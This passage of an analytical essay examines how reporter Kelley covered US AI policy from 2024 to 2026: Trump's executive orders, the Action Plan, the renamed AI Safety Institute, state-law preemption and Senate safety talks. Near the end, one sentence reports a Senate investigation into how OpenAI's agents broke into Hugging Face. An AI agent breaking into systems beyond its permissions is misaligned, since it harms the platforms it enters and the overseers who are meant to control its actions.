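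Kelley's confirmed story that day was Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025). Its summary line described the orders as mirroring tenets of the AI Action Plan, released earlier that Wednesday. This accurate description helped readers separate the plan's recommendations from the parts Trump had turned into instructions.

She also covered Trump's speech. Briefly's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI*, an aggregator's digest of her story, quotes him twice. He attacked "horrible, foolish regulation" but allowed for "sensible, smart regulation", and he argued that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from. None of the three orders addressed copyright, so his remark about payment expressed his view but did not direct agencies to do anything.

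### Early implementation

Kelley's reporting is better documented after July 2025. Her archives include several stories on how agencies, companies and Congress responded to the plan and the orders.

Kelley followed up on the "woke AI" order with "White House instructs agencies to stop using 'biased' AI", a story on OMB's instructions for making sure that the language models agencies contract for do not produce "woke" outputs. It addressed the question of procedure that Nextgov/FCW had left open in July. She had also covered advocacy groups' request that OMB keep Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, out of federal work because of its vulnerabilities and biased outputs. A more recent story in her Washington Technology archive reports that the General Services Administration had agreed a deal to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents.

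On exports, she reported that large technology firms hoped the Commerce Department's planned programme would build support abroad for "democratic" AI frameworks and help prevent "overly prescriptive" regulation. She also wrote about a White House meeting on the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort, launched in November 2025, to use AI in scientific research. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts the mission among the most significant initiatives since the plan. The summary of Kelley's story relies on the chief executive of Radical AI, who praised the mission's focus on goals and partnerships. He could describe the meeting first-hand, but he was not a neutral source because his company was taking part in it.

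On 24 September 2025, OSTP asked for comment on federal laws and regulations that could hinder AI, according to Duane Pozza of the law firm Wiley. This was one of the tasks in Nextgov/FCW's July story. Kelley's archives list no story on the request.

Her most direct follow-up to the plan was about the people needed to carry it out. House Democrats questioned the White House's technology lead about the effects of staff turnover, and several lawmakers worried that the administration's 2026 budget request would leave agencies short of money for the work. The story probably covers a January 2026 hearing on the plan, for which the House Science Committee (2026) published a charter. Democrats raised the concern, but Kelley had already reported evidence for it, including the firings at the National Science Foundation.

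Under the plan, that agency was to work with technology companies through the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot had begun under Biden's order. A later story in Kelley's Nextgov/FCW archive reports that the foundation was launching an operations centre to help make the resource permanent. At least one project from Biden's order therefore outlasted both the revocation and the staff cuts.

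## How far did the framing move from safety to competitiveness?

Biden opened Executive Order 14110 by writing that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and the first of the order's eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure. Trump's Executive Order 14179 makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. On its website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

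Biden presented AI itself as a source of danger, while Trump saw the main danger as another country getting ahead. The stated purpose did change, but the policies overlap more than this change suggests.

### Where the policies overlap

The second principle of Biden's order was to promote "responsible innovation, competition, and collaboration", which he expected would let the United States lead in AI. The order told agencies to make visas easier to get for foreign AI experts and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its powers to keep AI markets competitive. Biden mostly used "competition" to mean rivalry between companies, whereas Trump usually means rivalry between countries. Trump's Action Plan recommends reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden to check whether they burden AI innovation.

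The plan also kept a good deal of safety work. Its sections include "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", both under the heading of accelerating innovation. (Interpretability is research into how a model arrives at its outputs.) On biosecurity, Biden's order tied federal funding for life-science research to buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, and the plan recommends a similar condition. As Crossan and colleagues observed, the administration accepted that some limits on AI might be necessary for other objectives.

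The plan has no equivalent of Biden's rule that developers of the most powerful models must report to the government. So the two administrations differed less over which AI risks the government should study than over why it should study them and whether it should compel companies to help.

Some early verdicts on the shift away from safety look too strong. After Trump's first 100 days, Axios (2025) judged that the focus on AI safety was "all but dead in D.C." and quoted Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". That fairly described how officials were talking, but three months later the administration published a plan that included a safety research programme.

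### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The press release, listed on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

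Kelley's archives contain no story on the renaming. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) has no visible byline. Its summary line presents the change as a further sign of an "innovation-prioritizing approach", but according to the article, the centre would still write guidance, test models and make voluntary agreements with developers. Its new job was to argue on behalf of the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

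Lutnick also said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to impose standards, because its guidance was voluntary and companies chose whether to let it test their models. Nextgov/FCW quoted him without noting this, and the only other person it cited was Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, in comments from March 2024.

Other observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop found the body's primary role "more or less the same". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. FedScoop was right about the tasks in 2025, but Carvao's reading looks stronger a year later. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that Trump's June 2026 AI order did not mention the centre.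 A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the centre had recently announced new testing agreements and was then told to take the announcement down. The centre may still contribute indirectly, because the order has the commerce secretary work through the director of NIST, which houses the centre.

### Kelley's stories before and after

The headlines on Kelley's confirmed stories also seem to move from safety to competitiveness. In 2024 they mentioned the UN's resolution to keep AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and AI's potential to "amplify biological, chemical threats". In 2025 they covered three orders "to advance AI" and another against "cumbersome" state regulation. But the most loaded of these words came from the institutions she was covering. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" came from the UN resolution and "cumbersome" from Trump, and both headlines put the words in quotation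 marks.

Her opening paragraphs also stay close to the document she is covering. The 2024 story on the Department of Homeland Security's weapons report begins with the report's subject, the danger that AI could help attackers. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025), which the site's archive credits to Kelley, begins with the steps the order set in motion. She would have misreported both documents if she had opened the first story with innovation or the second with bioweapons.

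A reporter has more freedom in choosing whom to quote. Kelley's 2024 story quoted only the department, while her December 2025 story quoted five people from outside the administration. It began with two critics. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass a federal standard, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused the White House of listening only to technology executives. The story then quoted two trade associations that welcomed the order, and Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who thought that 50 sets of technical rules would be "self-sabotage" but wanted states to keep their powers over fraud, privacy and consumer protection. On this evidence, her sourcing became broader under Trump but no more favourable to the government.

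These stories are too few to represent all of Kelley's work, and the sister sites' choice of reprints skews the sample further. Most of the confirmed 2024 stories come from Defense One's archive, and many of the later ones come from Route Fifty. That difference alone could make it look as if Kelley had moved from covering weapons to covering state law.

### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed the "cumbersome" order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. Kelley had already reported that he planned to, after Congress failed to agree on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

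Kelley opened her story on the signing by saying that the order was meant "to federally preempt" state AI rules. An executive order cannot do that by itself. The law firm Proskauer said the order had no immediate effect on existing laws but created a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting them. Kelley's account of the steps made this reasonably clear. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws that interfered with federal policy, and a new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department would challenge them in court. States with "onerous" laws could lose some federal broadband money, and White House advisers would draft legislation for Congress.

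She got one part of the sequence wrong. She wrote that the Federal Communications Commission would "simultaneously" consider a national reporting standard for AI models, but the commission's 90-day period began only once Commerce had identified the state laws. Baker Botts (2026), another law firm, noted that the attorney general had set up the task force on 9 January 2026 and that it had not yet sued anyone, partly because it was waiting for the same list.

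Kelley also reported that the planned legislation would exempt state laws on child safety. Two months later, the White House sent Utah a memo opposing a Republican legislator's AI child-safety bill, which it called "unfixable", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). On 19 February 2026, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, defended the states' role at a Politico event in Washington. Kelley covered his remarks in Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). According to its summary line, he acknowledged the logic of Trump's plan for AI dominance, "but not at the expense of state laws ensuring safety". The article addresses both safety and competitiveness, and the disagreement is between two Republicans, so the two concerns do not divide along party lines here.

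The White House's four-page legislative framework, released on 20 March 2026, asked Congress for one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). It also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", where companies could try out AI under relaxed rules. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* reports that the White House wanted to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. PBS reported that states would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The summary of Kelley's story, "White House releases regulatory vision for AI", attributes the framework's loaded word "cumbersome" to the White House by saying that the White House "terms" state laws cumbersome.

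### The missed deadlines

The December order's 90-day deadline passed on 11 March 2026. More than a month later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, Commerce had still not published its evaluation of state laws or its conditions on broadband funding, and the FTC had not issued guidance on how consumer-protection law applies to AI models. An FTC spokesman said the guidance would come out "very soon". The White House replied with a general statement about its "bold and successful policy initiatives", and an official promised more progress in the following weeks and months.

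In 2024, by contrast, Biden's White House announced that agencies had met each round of deadlines, which overstated their record. Even so, Biden's agencies didn't necessarily work harder, because some of their tasks required only a draft, while Trump's Commerce Department had to publish a list of objectionable state laws, and that list might have to hold up in court.

The delay mattered because so much depended on that list. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by mid-June there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. State legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

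Kelley's Route Fifty archive, which stops soon after the March framework, has no story on the missed deadlines. Neither do the latest entries in her Nextgov/FCW archive, which date from roughly August and September 2026. She may have written one in between. She did report that winter that Republican leaders of the House Science Committee had asked the Government Accountability Office to review state and federal AI rules, a task that overlapped with the evaluation Commerce was due to produce.

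### Safety returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that moved policy partly back towards government scrutiny of new models. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but forbids any licensing requirement. The National Security Agency decides which models this covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, the order lets officials examine the model itself, but only if the company agrees.

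Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which has no visible byline, described an attempt to balance fears of "catastrophic" cyber risks with a "pro-innovation agenda". An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days of access, and the White House postponed the signing after industry complained. Defense One ran an edited version of the report as *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A reader of the second headline would expect a story about a concession to companies, although the two reports are nearly identical.

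Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the order and a national-security memorandum issued four days later as a "more cautious, custodial stance". Axios saw a policy that focused on cybersecurity and national security and left out broader AI safety. The two readings are compatible, since officials had become more worried about one kind of risk. The administration hardly changed how it presented itself. In its fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), it still boasted of having eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

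By September, safety was again a main subject of Kelley's reporting. Her archive includes stories on a Senate investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on a congressman's effort to add model-containment rules to a bill. Another story, probably from about 10 September, reported that senior members of the Senate Commerce Committee disagreed about safety-testing language and how to address "catastrophic risk". The headline attributes this to "people familiar", so she was reporting on a private negotiation and had no official document whose framing she could adopt. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) independently described a Senate dispute over how far to go.

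The senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by 29 September. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own framework, which gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

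Trump's response to a call for a slowdown is a better test of framing because several outlets covered the same remarks. In mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. On 13 September Trump said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) both led with his refusal to take the warnings seriously. Kelley's story, probably from 14 September or soon after, is headlined "Trump redoubles pro-AI stance amid calls to slow development".

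"Pro-AI" is the weaker choice of words. It implies that the other side was against AI, when three of them ran AI companies. The summary line corrects this by attributing the call to "industry leaders" and presenting the dispute as one about effective regulation. An editor may have written the headline, but the label makes Trump's position sound more positive than "downplays" or "dismisses" does.

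On 29 September the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with AI companies. Christian Robles, not Kelley, covered the announcement for Nextgov/FCW in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), reporting that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, which Trump described as companies agreeing to "self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A week later, Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) said a new "super intelligence" task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".
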